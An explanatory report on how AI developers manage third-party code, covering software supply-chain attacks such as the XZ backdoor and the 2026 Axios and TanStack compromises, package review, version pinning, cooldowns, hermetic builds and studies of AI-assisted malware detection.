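# Vendoring, hermetic builds and review of third-party code at AI developers

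## Where outside code enters an AI developer, and what can go wrong

Companies that train large AI models write only part of the software they run. The rest comes from outside, including numerical libraries, data loaders, web frameworks, and the many small utilities those depend on. Most of it is open source, and the people who wrote it usually have no contract with the company. Managing third-party code means deciding which outside software to allow, fixing its version, and checking that what runs is what someone approved. Two well-established techniques for this are vendoring and hermetic builds. Vendoring means copying outside source code into the company's own code tree and building from the copy. A hermetic build uses only declared, fixed inputs and cannot reach the network or the host machine's own tools.

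Attackers are increasingly interested in this route. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of malicious open-source packages that rose from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024, though better detection probably accounts for some of the rise. At an AI developer, such an attack could expose the model's weights, the training data and the credentials for both, because code inside a training job typically runs alongside them.

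### Packages, registries and what an install does

A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program needs. A transitive dependency is one that another dependency needs, and these chains can run several layers deep. Google Cloud's guidance for customers gives the example of the JavaScript package glob, which needs minimatch, which needs a third package, which needs balanced-match. Someone who installs glob gets all four packages and may never have heard of balanced-match. Enck, in *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, a 2026 conference keynote, said a software project usually has tens to hundreds of dependencies in total.

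AI developers mostly download packages from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Python matters most for model work. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes PyPI as a source of packages for training and inference pipelines worldwide. AI developers use JavaScript packages mainly in their apps and developer tools.

PyPI carries packages in two formats. A source distribution is an archive of the source code. A wheel is a ready-to-install ZIP archive of the files that the installer copies into place. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, when pip, the standard installer, cannot find a suitable wheel, it downloads the source distribution, builds a wheel from it and installs that. For packages with parts in C, C++ or Rust, the wheel contains machine code instead of the source for those parts, so a reviewer cannot simply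 read that code. Dietrich and White found binary components in 317 of 2,447 popular PyPI packages, about 13%.

Installing a package often does more than copy files. To build from a source distribution, pip has to run the package's own build instructions, which can be arbitrary Python. With the older setup.py format, that code can run even when a user only downloads the package with pip, according to *Python Package Installation Attacks*, an article from the security vendor Veracode.

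Installing a wheel skips the build step, but the wheel can still install code that runs soon afterwards. When Python starts, it reads certain configuration files ending in .pth and executes any line that begins with "import". The Python documentation's *site* page lists this behaviour as deprecated from version 3.15, but Python still executes the lines. Proulx (2026) reported that a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, used such a file in March 2026, so the malware ran every time Python started, even if no program imported the library.

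For years, npm packages could include scripts that ran automatically during installation. Enck called install scripts the primary attack vector of malicious packages on both npm and PyPI. In July 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, released npm version 12, which runs a dependency's install scripts or automatically compiles its native code only if the project has explicitly allowed it (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Version 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses by default. GitHub restricted Git packages because they could include a settings file that replaced the Git program, and so run code even with install scripts switched off (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

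The new defaults take away the attacker's earliest opportunity. The package's ordinary code still runs as soon as a program imports it.

### The ways in

At an AI developer, outside code arrives by at least six routes.

- Training and serving programs import outside libraries directly, on the machines that hold the models.
- Build pipelines, the automated systems that test, package and sign software, download tools and libraries as they run. OpenAI's pipeline for signing its Mac apps fetched a malicious release of the JavaScript library Axios this way, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).
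- Engineers install packages on their laptops. In May 2026 malware got into OpenAI through two employee devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).
- Notebooks, interactive documents in which a researcher runs code a piece at a time, often start with an install command.
- Container images, the bundles of files from which cluster jobs start, include operating-system packages as well as Python ones.
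- Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, can install packages by themselves.

Developers also bring in a lot of code without a package manager. In material on its framework for consuming open source, Microsoft lists downloads with wget and curl, cloned repositories, pasted source, and binaries that developers check directly into their own code. Microsoft concludes that a company has little chance of securing all this unless its teams follow one uniform process. Such a process is hard to impose on research groups, because their code changes daily and much of it never becomes a product.

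### Five failures

A control that works well against one kind of bad package can be useless against another, so it helps to keep five failures apart.

The first is a hijacked maintainer account. A maintainer runs an open-source project and can publish its releases, so an attacker who steals a maintainer's password or access token can publish malware under the project's own name. In March 2026, hackers used a developer's account to publish two infected updates to the Axios library, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by the news site Axios, which has no connection with the library.

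Attackers also publish malicious packages under confusing names. Enck's examples include a one-character misspelling ("req7est"), a plausible add-on ("openai-dev"), and names that language models make up and attackers then register. In a variant called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal package, so that a misconfigured installer picks the public copy. Dietrich and White cite the torchtriton attack on test releases of PyTorch, a framework for training models.

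If an attacker tampers with the process that builds a package from source code, the source can look clean while the published package does not match it. In May 2026, attackers used the release pipeline of TanStack, a JavaScript project, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes without directly compromising its npm credentials, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The registry accepted them under the project's legitimate publishing identity, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* records, so a check of the publisher's identity would have passed.

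An attacker can become an insider in an open-source project by doing useful work, and later abuse that position. According to the timeline in Enck's talk, the contributor behind the backdoor in XZ, a compression library, sent a first patch in October 2021 and added the malicious code in early 2024.

The last failure starts with a maintainer's honest mistake rather than an attack. The maintainer releases code with a flaw, and somebody later finds that it lets outsiders in, as with the Java logging library Log4j in 2021. AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. Enck pointed to 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had identified by February 2026.

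Attacks that rely on confusing package names are the most common. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, among the roughly 700 to 800 new projects created each day. Malware in an established package is rarer, but it reaches people who already trust and use the package. PyPI also describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use those tokens to infect more projects.

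### A data loader, wanted this week

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer finds a library that reads training examples from storage and feeds them to the accelerators faster than the team's current code. She wants it in a training run this week. The case is fictional, but nothing about it is unusual. The library brings 24 transitive dependencies, one of them with compiled code. She types one name and the installer fetches 25 packages, possibly from two dozen separate groups of maintainers, and any one of their accounts would serve an attacker. (At the rate in Dietrich and White's sample, 25 popular packages would include about three with compiled parts, so her request is on the easy side.)

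If the company had every control in place, the request would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Review. A person, a tool or both decide whether to let the packages in at all.
2. Pinning. The project names the exact version of each dependency, ideally with a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes. Pinning the library alone would leave its 24 dependencies free to move, so a lockfile records the version, and usually the hash, of all 25.
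3. A cooldown. The installer ignores any release that has not yet been public for a set time, for example three days. Some tools call the setting minimumReleaseAge.
4. An internal mirror. A company-run server supplies the packages in place of the public registry.
5. Vendoring. An engineer copies the source into the company's own code tree.
6. A hermetic build. The company compiles that source with no network access and only declared inputs.
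7. A repeat build. If a build is reproducible, repeating it from the same source and instructions gives a bit-for-bit identical file, and a mismatch calls for an explanation. Provenance, a signed record of which source and which build process produced a file, helps answer the same question.
8. Admission control. When the training job is about to start, a check refuses any code that does not meet the company's policy.

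In practice, companies skip some of these. Google Cloud, for instance, treats the mirror and vendoring as alternatives, recommending a private registry where possible and vendoring otherwise.

The table shows the effect of each control used alone and working as intended. The entries are judgements based on how the controls operate, not measured success rates.

| Control | Hijacked account | Confusing name | Tampered build | Patient insider | Honest but vulnerable version |
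|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Partly: only if the bad release is the one under review | Mostly: a reviewer can check the name against the real project | Rarely: the source can look clean | Rarely: the insider writes code to pass review | Known flaws only |
| Pinning with a lockfile | Stops later bad releases, not one already pinned | Not on first install; later it blocks a swapped file | Stops later bad releases, not one already pinned | Only delays it | No: keeps the flawed version in place |
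| Cooldown | Mostly, if others notice in time | Partly: recent fakes only | Mostly, if others notice in time | No: discovery can take weeks or longer | No: can delay the fix |
| Internal mirror | Partly: one place to block a release after discovery | Mostly, if it serves approved names only | Partly: one place to block a release after discovery | Only after discovery | Partly: one place to scan for known flaws |
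| Vendoring | Mostly: the copy changes only when an engineer updates it | Partly: the copy passes through code review | Mostly, if the company builds from clean source | No: the bad source comes along | No: can slow the upgrade |
| Hermetic build | Partly: malicious build steps cannot fetch more code or send secrets out | No, once someone has declared the package | Protects the company's build, not the maintainers' | No | No |
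| Repeat build | Only if the published file differs from the public source | No: a fake package can rebuild perfectly | Mostly, for packages that rebuild reliably | No, if the bad code is in the source | No |
| Admission control | Only code that skipped the earlier checks | Only code that skipped the earlier checks | Only code that skipped the earlier checks | No, if the package has approval | Partly: can refuse versions with known flaws |

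The defences are weakest against a patient insider, and SLSA, an industry set of guidelines for software supply chains, offers little help there either. Its *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists no current mitigation for a harmful change that looks harmless to its reviewer. For malicious producers, it relies on consumers to judge whom to trust, based on factors such as an active user base or a reputation to lose. Hamer and colleagues reached a similar result from 106 reports on the attacks on SolarWinds (a tampered build), Log4j and XZ. They matched the attackers' techniques against 73 defensive tasks from ten security frameworks. Only 27 of the tasks countered techniques in all three cases, and a company that adopted all 73 would still be exposed. One of the gaps was support to keep open-source projects sustainable, which consumers' checks cannot provide.

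The first and last columns of the table also conflict. A rule that keeps out a malicious release published on Tuesday will also keep out a security fix published that day, unless someone writes an exception. GitHub reviewed a year of attacks on npm and on its own build service and concluded that no single security capability can stop them, which the table helps explain. For the researcher, the compiled dependency is the hardest of the 25 to review, because a reviewer can't rely on reading the source to check its wheel.

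Outsiders learn about these controls at AI developers mostly from the firms' own engineering posts, conference talks and incident notices. The notices tend to be the most specific. In its two notices from 2026, OpenAI named settings that were missing from the affected pipeline and laptops. But companies choose what to disclose, and a notice mostly covers the part of the system that failed. If a firm has published nothing about a control, that is only weak evidence that the firm lacks it.

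## Deciding whether to let a package in

The researcher who wants the faster data loader first needs permission. In a full review, she files a request, software checks the package, a person looks at anything the software flagged, someone agrees to own the package, and the company decides how to treat later versions. Companies differ greatly in which steps they emphasize, and the published approval processes do less to look for malicious code than an outsider might expect.

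### Anthropic before and after automation

The most detailed public account of package review at an AI developer is an undated case study of Anthropic by Socket, which sells Anthropic software that scans open-source packages. Anthropic's engineers used to review every dependency by hand. One of them, Ziyad Edher, told Socket that a review took 15 minutes and that the team did 5 to 10 a day, which comes to roughly 6 to 12 hours in a five-day week. At 15 minutes each, the data loader and its 24 transitive dependencies would have taken a little over 6 hours. But 15 minutes is only enough to look at a project's history and skim its install code, not to read a numerical library.

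Now a developer requests a package through Anthropic's internal tooling, which passes it to Socket's service. The service returns scores. If they meet thresholds set in advance, the package gets automatic approval, and otherwise it goes to a person. Socket puts the reduction in manual review at 95% and the saving for security engineers at more than five hours a week. Those figures fit together, since 95% of the old minimum is just under 6 hours. At that rate one or two of the researcher's 25 packages would wait for a person. (This is rough, because Socket uses 95% both for the share of reviews it automated and for the fall in time spent.)

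The case study is marketing and measures only labour. Socket does not say what the thresholds are, how many malicious packages the system caught, or how many it let through. Edher's argument for the change is modest and fairly persuasive. He called the software "likely much better than me manually reviewing the seventh dependency of the day".

### What each sign is worth

A reviewer, human or automatic, usually starts by checking the name and the maintainers. The download count, the project's age and the link to its repository normally show within a minute or two whether this is the project the researcher meant. This check works well against fake names, the most common attack. A maintainer's good reputation is weaker evidence, because an attacker may have hijacked the account, or a patient insider may have built up the reputation on purpose.

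Install scripts are a strong sign that an npm package is malicious. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 81.6% of the 6,420 malicious package versions it collected declared a script to run at installation, compared with 2.2% of npm packages in an older study it cites. The sign may be becoming less useful now that npm no longer runs dependencies' scripts by default. It is already weaker on PyPI. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 malicious packages that its scanner had caught there and found that only 35 had the malicious code in setup.py, the file that runs at installation.

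Network and file access alone are weak evidence of malware, because harmless packages use the same functions. Guo and colleagues tested one scanner, Packj, in a mode that flags any package calling sensitive functions. It caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of 7,288 popular harmless packages. GuardDog, a free scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, looks for more specific patterns, such as a code path from private data to a network connection. It caught 89.9% of the malware, and only about 3% of its alerts were false. A data loader has to read files and fetch data over the network, so it is more useful for a reviewer to check what it sends out and to whom.

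Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, strongly discourages third-party code that contains compiled binaries, obfuscated code or minified code (code shortened until people can barely read it), because a reviewer cannot tell what such files do. A company that trains models can't follow that rule strictly, since much of its numerical software arrives compiled. For the researcher's one compiled dependency, the reviewer can either trust the publisher or ask for a build from source.

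The licence determines whether the company may legally use the code, but it provides no evidence about whether the code is safe. Licensing takes up a surprising amount of the published review processes.

### Google's approvals are mostly about licences and owners

Google keeps third-party code in one shared source tree and publishes much of its internal guidance on that code. It requires a new package to be approved by a central group that reviews third-party code, by a language specialist for some languages, and by at least one other person who has agreed to own the package. According to Google's *Adding Code to //third_party*, the work should take an engineer a few hours and the review normally arrives within a day.

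The central group's checklist in Google's *Third-Party Reviewers* covers the licence, the descriptive metadata, the directory, the number of versions, and whether two full-time employees are listed as owners. A reviewer may get about a dozen changes a week, and most should take only a few minutes. The checklist does not include looking for malicious code, though reviewers are told to raise anything that looks off.

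Security review runs separately. An automatic tracker detects new packages and contacts their owners, and an engineer adding a package that will process users' content or poses some other risk is supposed to contact the security team directly. The team can ask for a safer interface or limit which projects may use the package. Google describes this review as asynchronous and unlikely to delay a launch. A package can therefore be in the tree, and perhaps in use, before a security engineer has looked at it.

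Once a package is in, its owners do most of the work. Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities* requires them to watch for new vulnerabilities, patch them promptly, keep to versions that the original project still supports, and find a successor before stepping down. If they can't find one, the library must be removed. Ownership is probably the part of Google's process that helps most against unintentional flaws like the one in Log4j, which no amount of checking on the first day would have caught. It is also the part least suited to research code. The researcher may have moved on from the data loader in a month, and someone would still have to look after 25 packages.

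Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system, has stricter written rules. All outside code goes to an Open Source Review Board before anyone adds it. For packages in the programming language Rust, Fuchsia's *External Rust crates* tells engineers to allow about a week for a response and to list every transitive dependency the board has not already approved. But the test is again compliance with Fuchsia's licensing policy. Fuchsia's *Third-party source code management* adds a reviewer from the security team only for projects that count as security-critical. Under this process, the researcher would miss her training run while waiting for a licence check.

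Fuchsia's build system does not run the build scripts that come with crates. An engineer has to replace each script with fixed configuration. This rule improves security by closing off one way for an outsider's code to run during a build, and it takes no reviewer time when a crate is under review.

### Sharing the work of reading

Thousands of companies depend on the same packages, and most either check them separately or don't check them at all. Google announced in *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) that it would collect and publish audits of the crates its open-source projects use. Other projects can import these audits with cargo-vet, a Mozilla tool that compares a project's dependencies with a file of past audits.

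The records are useful because each one certifies something definite. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two levels:

- "Safe-to-run" means that someone can compile, run and test the crate on a workstation without surprises such as reading sensitive files, installing software or contacting untrusted servers.
- "Safe-to-deploy" means that the crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input.

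Even at the higher level, the auditor only has to read enough of the crate to understand its uses of powerful functions, such as file access, and its blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust does not guarantee memory safety.

The Fuchsia project adds a score from 0 to 4 for the risk that unsafe code misbehaves, and by default accepts nothing above 2. Any trusted developer may certify a crate as safe to run or deploy, but only a specialist group can give risk scores, apart from a 0 for crates with no unsafe code. Auditors can also record that a crate fails a criterion, which blocks the crate even if Fuchsia had exempted it. A failure recorded by a partner project has the same effect.

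Chromium sets its standard for a crate according to where the code will run. Its *unsafe Rust Guidelines* require a crate in the main browser process to be safe to deploy, score 2 or lower, and pass a separate check of any cryptography it contains. Chromium also exempts crates from a few publishers it trusts, such as the Rust project. The exemption saves a lot of reading, but it would let a bad release through if somebody hijacked one of those publishers' accounts.

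An AI developer could borrow the idea of setting a lower standard for packages on a scratch machine than for those on the training cluster. The audits themselves would help less, because they cover Rust and the researcher's 25 packages are in Python. Python also has no "unsafe" marker for the code an auditor should concentrate on. Any line of a Python package can open a file or a network connection.

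### What reading the source would have revealed in XZ

The XZ backdoor is a good test of source review because its author had two years to prepare it for reviewers. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found it after noticing that SSH logins on test versions of Debian Linux were using too much processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma, the library inside XZ, and then to malicious code in releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a server over SSH without logging in, according to Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*.

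The attacker split the malicious code between the public repository and the release archives. Most of it was in the repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. A compression library has good reason to keep damaged files for its tests, so these would not have seemed strange, although Freund noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The line that triggered the attack was only in the release archives. During a build, it unpacked a script from the test files, and the script altered the build instructions, but only on x86-64 Linux machines with particular build tools, and as part of a Debian or RPM package build. Any other build produced a clean library.

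A reviewer who read only the repository would therefore have found two unexplained binary files and nothing that triggered them. The trigger was in the archive, but finding it there meant noticing one odd line in build files that few people open. The best chance of catching the backdoor was to compare the archive with the repository and ask about every difference, which was hard because such archives often include generated build files that the repository lacks. A reviewer with 15 minutes would almost certainly have approved XZ. An engineer who says he is not a security researcher eventually found the backdoor by watching the software run.

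The case is also relevant to which files a reviewer can skip. Chromium's checklist for Rust crates exempts tests, benchmarks and examples from review. That is sensible only if nothing in the build can read the test folder, which is another argument for Fuchsia's ban on build scripts.

Language models may do better than a hurried person here. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini on compiled copies of XZ, one clean and one backdoored. Each model summarised how the library had changed, then judged from its own summaries and from the other model's whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 judged it malicious from both sets of summaries. GPT-5 mini judged it malicious from GPT-5's summaries but harmless from its own. The approach is promising for compiled files, which people can hardly read. But this was a single, famous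 case from 2024, and the models may have seen descriptions of it in training.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

Provenance would have made the XZ attack harder. If users had accepted only archives that a public build service made from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the trigger in the repository too, where someone might have read it.

Signed publishing does much less against a stolen identity. In the Axios compromise of March 2026, the attacker posed as a company, persuaded the maintainer to install malware, and then published from the maintainer's logged-in browser session. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a newsletter by a developer whom the same campaign had targeted, argues that if Axios had used signed publishing, the malicious release would have carried a valid signature in the right name. The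 TanStack attack two months later was a real case of a malicious release with such a signature.

A reviewer can use provenance to rule out a swapped file or an unknown build machine. The package's contents still need to be inspected, and a verified-publisher badge may make people less likely to inspect them.

### Whether AI can do the reading

Anthropic already relies on AI to review its own code. Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026) that its model Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Several AI agents, each with a narrow job, review every proposed change alongside conventional scanners. Anthropic sorts its code by risk. A person must approve every change to some codebases. In others, Claude can review and merge changes, and people later check a sample weighted towards the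 riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where it only comments and people make the decisions until they trust it. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past it.

Most of those procedures would transfer easily to outside packages. A company could let software approve a small, pure-Python utility for a notebook and have a person review anything compiled or meant for a training job. It could also audit a sample of the automatic approvals and plant malicious packages in the queue to see which get through.

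The evidence that the reviewers work applies less well to outside packages. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai, but those were mistakes nobody had tried to hide. He gives no catch rate for the planted malicious changes. Anthropic's agents also see past incidents and internal discussions, and they review changes made inside the company. An outside package comes from strangers, has to be reviewed whole, and is sometimes partly machine code.

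Several groups have measured how well AI reviewers assess packages. The most recent study, *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), tested three inexpensive models on 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages, half of them malicious. Its authors work at Socket or received funding from it. Guo and colleagues compared two designs built on one older model, GPT-4.1 mini. Montaruli and colleagues used a conventional machine-learning classifier with no language model, but the table includes their study because they tested the classifier on live PyPI traffic.

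| Test | Malware missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, all files | 7–12% | 0–0.5% |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, the 512 largest files | 28–40% | 0–1.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, model judges the code alone | 56% | 0.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, model also sees similar known malware | 6% | 1.5% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI, loose setting | 9% | 10% |
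| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI, strict setting | 57% | 0.1% |

The set-up around the model greatly affects its miss rate. Guo and colleagues tested a design that makes the model challenge its own first verdict. The model reversed many correct detections, and the miss rate was 56%. They rebuilt this design from a research paper, so the figure does not measure the performance of Socket's product. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested much the same design with newer models and a different sample, and found a miss rate of only about 10%.

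Scanners have trouble with large files. Most of those tested in *CASHEWS* could not read about 30% of the large files. *CASHEWS* counted a skipped file as approved, because that is the practical effect at a registry. A program that first unpacked and trimmed the files cut the misses to between 16% and 22%. Attackers already exploit this weakness. In June 2026, somebody hid malware in the npm package ai-sdk-ollama as a list of 1.3 million numbers, which made the file 4.5 megabytes. A simpler remedy is for a company to have a person review any file the scanner could not read.

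Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, mostly small or older, in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. The models missed few malicious packages, but in about half of the configurations most of the packages they flagged were harmless. Results varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The detection test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The researchers recommend using such models to sort packages before human review.

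All these numbers probably overstate how well the reviewers would detect a targeted attack. Someone had already caught the malware used in the tests, and Guo and colleagues found that 80% of theirs did nothing to evade detection. Montaruli and colleagues' classifier detected about 95% of the malware in a standard test set but 69% in live packages, with the same allowance for false alarms. The *CASHEWS* test excluded compiled code, so it provides no evidence about the hardest of the researcher's 25 packages.

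However, the models in these tests were cheap or old. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, read about 97% of the 4,884 files for under nine dollars. A registry needs prices that low, but a company that checks ten packages a day could afford a far stronger model, and none of these studies tested one. The company could also tolerate a setting that flags more packages. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, five to ten requests a day would produce one false alarm every one to three weeks.

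### Later versions

An approval covers only the version someone reviewed, but packages keep changing. Google lets engineers update a package as often as they like without repeating the approval process. Fuchsia sends an updated crate back to its board only if the licence or the dependencies have changed. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack in 2026 were all new versions of established packages, so a review of only the first version would not have covered them.

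Reviewing every update by hand is impractical for a company of any size. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 Python dependencies of a large software company for 37 days and counted 1,596 releases, about 43 a day. At Anthropic's old rate of 15 minutes per release, reviewing them would take almost 11 hours a day. Their classifier, at its loose setting, raised 46 alerts, which would take less than 12 hours to review over the whole period. No attack hit any of the 584 packages in that time, so all 46 alerts were false and the trial could not show whether the classifier would have caught an attack.

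The kind of AI review Clinton describes suits updates better than new packages. An update to a Python package is mostly a list of lines changed from the previous version, much like the changes Anthropic's agents already read. For the researcher's loader, a workable rule would be to have software read the changes in each new version and have a person review any update that adds an install script, a compiled file, a dependency or a network destination.

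## Fixing versions and waiting before updates

Pinning a package to an approved version, such as 1.4.2, prevents the installer from fetching 1.4.3 instead. A pinned project still has to update occasionally, and it could then pick up a release that an attacker published an hour earlier. A cooldown guards against this by making the project wait a set time after a release is published before installing it.

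### One dependency, four ways to name it

Call the researcher's data loader shardloader (an invented name). She can ask for it loosely or precisely:

| Method | What her project records | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | `shardloader>=1.4,<2` | The loader, with every new 1.x release, and its 24 dependencies |
| Exact version | `shardloader==1.4.2` | The file the registry supplies as 1.4.2, and the 24 dependencies |
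| Exact version with hash | `shardloader==1.4.2 --hash=sha256:7d1f…` | The 24 dependencies, unless they have hashes too |
| Full lockfile | Version and hash of all 25 packages | None of the 25, until someone regenerates the file |

A version range is convenient because it lets in bug fixes automatically, but it can let in malware the same way. At the release rate Montaruli and colleagues measured, the researcher's 25 packages would have about 13 releases a week, and a job that reinstalls the packages every morning would pick up most of those releases without anyone reviewing them. Loose version requests are common. PyPI estimated from download rates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs during the March 2026 compromise took the newest version.

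Pinning a dependency to an exact version keeps out new releases, but it doesn't fully fix the contents. A release on PyPI can consist of several files, such as one wheel for Linux and another for Windows, and maintainers can add files later. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious wheel to a version that people have trusted for years. In July 2026 PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method.

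Given a hash, the installer checks the downloaded file against it and rejects the file if even one byte differs. Once one requirement has a hash, pip requires a hash for every package it is about to install, so a hash for shardloader alone would make the installation fail until the researcher supplied the other 24. Version 26.2 added an option to turn off this rule, according to the release *Announcement* (2026) from PyPA, the group that maintains pip. A project that uses the option could check the loader and leave its dependencies unchecked.

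A tool works out which versions fit together and writes them, with their hashes, to a lockfile, which can get long. When the programmer Willison (2026) locked two packages and their dependencies, the file ran to 519 lines. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` output, which many people treat as a lockfile, isn't one, because it lists versions without hashes.

A lockfile still has gaps. If pip has to build one of the 25 packages from source, it first downloads build tools, which the lockfile usually doesn't cover. The researcher can avoid this by accepting only wheels, but she then depends on whoever compiled them. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that a library can't pass its lockfile on to the programs that use it, and that regenerating a lockfile updates every dependency as far as the project's version ranges allow.

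He and colleagues simulated a year of updates for JavaScript packages and projects from npm and GitHub. Pinning only the direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable code. In projects with 498 or more dependencies in total, about 26% of the GitHub projects they studied, it also increased exposure to malicious updates. npm can install several versions of one package side by side, and exact pins make it harder to share a single copy, so the project ends up with more packages that can change. A Python environment holds only one version of each package, so this effect probably doesn't carry over to training code, but it could matter for the JavaScript in an AI developer's apps. In both languages, the remedy is to lock the versions of all dependencies, including indirect ones.

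### The Python tools in late 2026

Python's main installers can now lock versions and enforce a cooldown, although some of these features are new. The pip entries describe version 26.2, from summer 2026.

| Tool | Lockfile | Cooldown setting |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Writes and installs from pylock.toml, both experimental | `uploaded-prior-to`: a date or a number of days |
| uv | Its own uv.lock; also installs from pylock.toml | `exclude-newer`: a date or a duration, with exceptions by package or by registry |
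| Poetry | Its own poetry.lock | `solver.min-release-age`, from version 2.4 |
| conda and Mamba | Separate formats | Only proposed for conda; in Mamba since August 2026 |

The file pylock.toml follows PEP 751, a 2025 Python standard that lets different tools share a lockfile. For about a year, uv was the only tool that could install from a pylock.toml file, according to InfoQ (2026). pip's support matters more for adoption because pip comes with Python. pip 26.1 added this support, along with cooldowns expressed in days, but PyPA's *Announcement* of that version warns that the pip team may still change or remove the lockfile feature. A company that wants a stable format today is probably better off with uv's or Poetry's own.

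According to documentation from its developer, Astral, uv checks when each file reached the registry, not when the version was released, so it would also ignore a malicious wheel that someone added yesterday to an old version. It stores the calculated cutoff in the lockfile and moves it only when someone asks for new versions. The cutoff doesn't apply to packages that come straight from a Git repository. If a registry supplies no upload time for a file, uv treats the file as unavailable, which can surprise a company whose internal server omits those times.

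uv and pip also accept a fixed date, which serves a different purpose. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from March can ask for the packages as they stood in March. That is useful for reproducing results, but the date doesn't move forward, so she would receive no later security fixes.

### Tags and commit hashes in build pipelines

Build pipelines have another kind of dependency. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, a pipeline is a file called a workflow, and many of its steps are ready-made programs called actions that other people publish. The workflow names each action together with a reference to its code:

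| Reference | Code it selects | Can the code change? |
|---|---|---|
| `@main` | The newest code | Yes, with every change the maintainers make |
| `@v4` | Whatever the maintainers currently label version 4 | Yes, maintainers often move this tag on purpose |
| `@v4.1.2` | The release labelled 4.1.2 | It shouldn't, but whoever controls the repository can normally move the tag |
| `@8f4b7c…` (a full commit hash) | One exact state of the code | No |

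Referring to an action by a tag such as `@v4.1.2` gives less protection than fixing the exact version of a Python package, because a tag is only a label. An attacker who takes over the repository can move the tag to malicious code, and every workflow that uses the tag will run that code the next time it starts. Git calculates a commit hash from the code and its history, so changed code has a different hash. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to use hashes in their release workflows. In spring 2026, attackers placed a malicious tag in an action published by the security company Checkmarx. The tag was exposed for about 80 minutes, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*.

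Cooldowns work less well for actions than for packages. Nesbitt, who compared cooldown features across package managers, found that GitHub's update tool measures an action's age from the date of the tagged commit. A tag released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown if it points to a 100-day-old commit. Git also lets people choose the dates of their commits, so an attacker could backdate one.

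A commit hash fixes only the action's own code. If the action installs packages when it runs, those need a lockfile or a cooldown too.

### OpenAI and the Axios release

In March 2026 OpenAI had a workflow that neither fixed versions nor waited before updates. The attack began with the JavaScript library Axios, whose maintainer had installed malware after a fake business meeting. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

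The maintainer later published a timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March the attacker published Axios 1.14.1. Axios's own code was unchanged, but the release had a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which carried the malware. The security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds later and eventually confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers, according to VentureBeat (2026). At around 01:00 outsiders noticed the problem and users began to report it, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another Axios developer raised the alarm and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, 2 hours and 54 minutes after 1.14.1 was published.

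During that time, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and the material for notarization, Apple's check of software before distribution. The certificate covered ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. Macs use such a certificate to confirm who made an app, so someone who stole it could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

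OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, and the order of the steps. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It still treated the certificate as stolen, which seems right, since the alternative was to rely on the timing having prevented the theft.

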